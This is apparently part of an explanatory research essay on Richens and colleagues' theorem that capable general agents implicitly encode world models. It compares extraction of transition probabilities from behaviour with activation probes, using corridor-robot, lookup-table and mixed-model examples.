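One proposal is to check one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition. In one experiment, a 625-cell maze had a key and a door where an agent had passed the check, and a pen and paper where it had not. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

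The check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, which Lu and colleagues suggest taking from a simulator or logged data. Extracting the agent's estimate afterwards does not require this information. The method is therefore useful for finding where an agent's implied model is accurate, but we can no longer do the whole test without independent information about the environment.

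### What replaces the limit on the decoder?

This theorem's definition of a world model doesn't limit how complicated the extraction procedure may be, but Richens and colleagues fix the procedure before anyone specifies the environment. The same procedure must work for every environment and agent that meet the assumptions, with only the policy as input.

Using a fixed procedure blocks one way of making the test trivial. A researcher who designs a decoder for one flat could build in the fact that the robot gets over the doorsill 70% of the time, and the decoder would then give the right answer for any robot, even one with no world model. A fixed procedure can't have the answer for each flat built in. If it returns 0.9 for a robot in one flat and 0.2 for a robot in another, the difference must come from the robots' choices. Richens and colleagues contrast this procedure with probes, which researchers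 fit to a particular network using labels. They argue that fitting a probe can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

We could make the same demand of decoders that read activations. Suppose all ten moves count towards the parity in one corridor, but the last move doesn't count in another. The copying robot stores the same log in both corridors. Whenever the last move is a step to the right, the correct parities differ, so no single decoder can be right in both, however complex it is. The expanding robot also fails, because it stores the same 1,024 products in both. Tracking robots built for the two corridors pass, because one decoder can copy the same coordinate from each. Masking robots also pass, with a decoder that multiplies two numbers.

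This result is attractive because it excludes the copying robot without any limit on complexity. But it relies on the engineers having put the parity in the same place in both tracking robots. Nothing ensures this for networks trained separately, so a decoder fixed in advance would usually fail on them even if they tracked the parity perfectly. If we refit the decoder for each network, the rules of each corridor can enter the decoder through the labels, and the copying robot passes again. Extraction from behaviour avoids this problem because goals and actions have the same meaning for every agent.

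The copying robot would also pass if a fixed decoder could read its output stage as well as its log. In each corridor, the output stage multiplies the moves that count there, so the decoder could find the rule in the output stage and apply it to the log. A procedure that queries the policy likewise benefits from everything the policy does between receiving a goal and choosing an action.

### Computation, queries and lookup tables

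Fixing the procedure in advance limits which facts about the environment it can contain, but not how much it can compute. The procedure in the proof computes very little, since it only finds the point where the agent's choice switches and divides by the number of attempts. The agent has to judge which alternative is more likely, and it may use any amount of computation to do so.

Extracting the model from behaviour settles whether the decoder or the policy did the computation by crediting the policy with all of it. Suppose we give the corridor robots the goal "beep now if you are in an even cell, or flash now if you are in an odd one". The tracking robot can act on its stored parity at once, while the copying robot has to multiply ten moves first. If both choose correctly, no procedure that observes only their choices can tell them apart. Letting a decoder do anything that the rest of the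 network can do gives the same result.

The theorem doesn't limit the number of queries either. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per goal, trying each value of *k* in turn could take 100,000 queries. Richens and colleagues suggest a binary search, which would take about six queries per probability, or 12,000 in all.

The length of the goals is a bigger problem. In the proof's formal language, "at most *k* crossings in 50 attempts" is a list of every permitted order of successes and failures. Together, the two alternatives list all 2⁵⁰ possible orders, which is over 10¹⁵. Cifuentes uses goals that contain only two sequences each, and their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts. These shorter goals make the test more realistic, but a researcher still has to be able to give the agent arbitrary goals of this kind.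 This isn't possible with Othello-GPT, which only predicts moves and accepts no goals.

A giant lookup table that lists the best action for every goal and every history also passes. Its failure rate is zero, so the procedure recovers the environment's transition probabilities from it accurately. Altair's cap on the length of a policy's description would exclude the table, but Richens and colleagues have no such cap because their theorem doesn't depend on how the agent stores its policy.

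Nobody could fill in the table without information about the environment, which is what the theorem establishes. Together, the rows determine how often a robot gets over the doorsill, even though no row contains that number. If containing a world model means carrying enough information to reconstruct the environment's dynamics, the table contains one, so people who want to exclude the table must mean something more.

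### Dynamics and current state

The theorem also concerns fixed facts about the environment, such as the chance of getting over a doorsill, whereas probes usually look for things that change from moment to moment, such as the robot's position. We extract the chance of getting over the doorsill by comparing the policy's choices across many goals. A probe looks for the robot's position in the activations at one time. In the original theorem the agent can see the state, so finding the current state inside it would be unremarkable.

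A policy can have either kind of information without the other. In Cifuentes's extreme case, where every state looks the same, we can infer the transition probabilities from an optimal agent's choices, although the agent may have no information about which state it is in. The tracking robot stores the current parity but only lights a lamp, and we can't infer from its behaviour how likely the next move is to be a step to the right.

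Richens and colleagues note that their procedure can miss a model that a probe would find. If an agent has learned its environment well but plans badly, its choices may not reflect what it has learned. The theorem therefore can't replace a definition of what it means for a representation to contain the current state, and anyone who looks for that state in the activations still has to choose a decoder class.

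### A model that is stored nowhere

Richens and colleagues state their result more strongly in some places than in others. They write that an agent cannot be trained for long, varied tasks without learning a world model. When Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the work at a conference as *General agents need world models*, they told general readers that "there is no capability without understanding". But in the paper's discussion of its limits, they say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their most exact description is that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model.

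The agent structure problem requires more than informational equivalence. The agent in the comment on Wentworth's post is an example, since it adjusts its plan to suit many candidate world models without ever storing an overall one. Suppose it has two candidates for the doorsill, one with *p* = 0.6 and one with *p* = 0.8, which fit the evidence equally well and so get equal weight. We ask it to choose between at most *k* and more than *k* crossings in ten attempts. For *k* = 6, the chance of at most six crossings is 62% under one candidate and 12% under the other, an average of 37%. For *k* = 7, the average is 58%. The agent therefore switches at 7, and we extract an estimate of 0.7, although neither candidate has that value.

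If the true probability is 0.7, this agent chooses correctly for every value of *k*, and the extracted model is exactly right. Yet 0.7 appears in neither candidate, and the agent never computes it. Its memory holds a plan and, briefly, one candidate or the other. The example is less extreme than the lookup table, because the candidates are small world models and the agent uses them to improve its plan. But the agent lacks what Wentworth asked for, a lasting world model separate from its search for a plan.

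The commenter suggests looking for a proof that the most efficient version of such an agent keeps its world model separate from its planning. In his hypothetical example, a computer trains robots by keeping each day's best performers and deploying more like them. This process has no obvious world model. To speed it up, the computer could learn to predict how well a robot will do and search for robots it predicts will do well, which would give it a separate model and a separate search. A theorem about this would have to assume a limit on the agent's computation as well as good performance. Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes only good performance, so it applies equally to agents with and without a separate world model.
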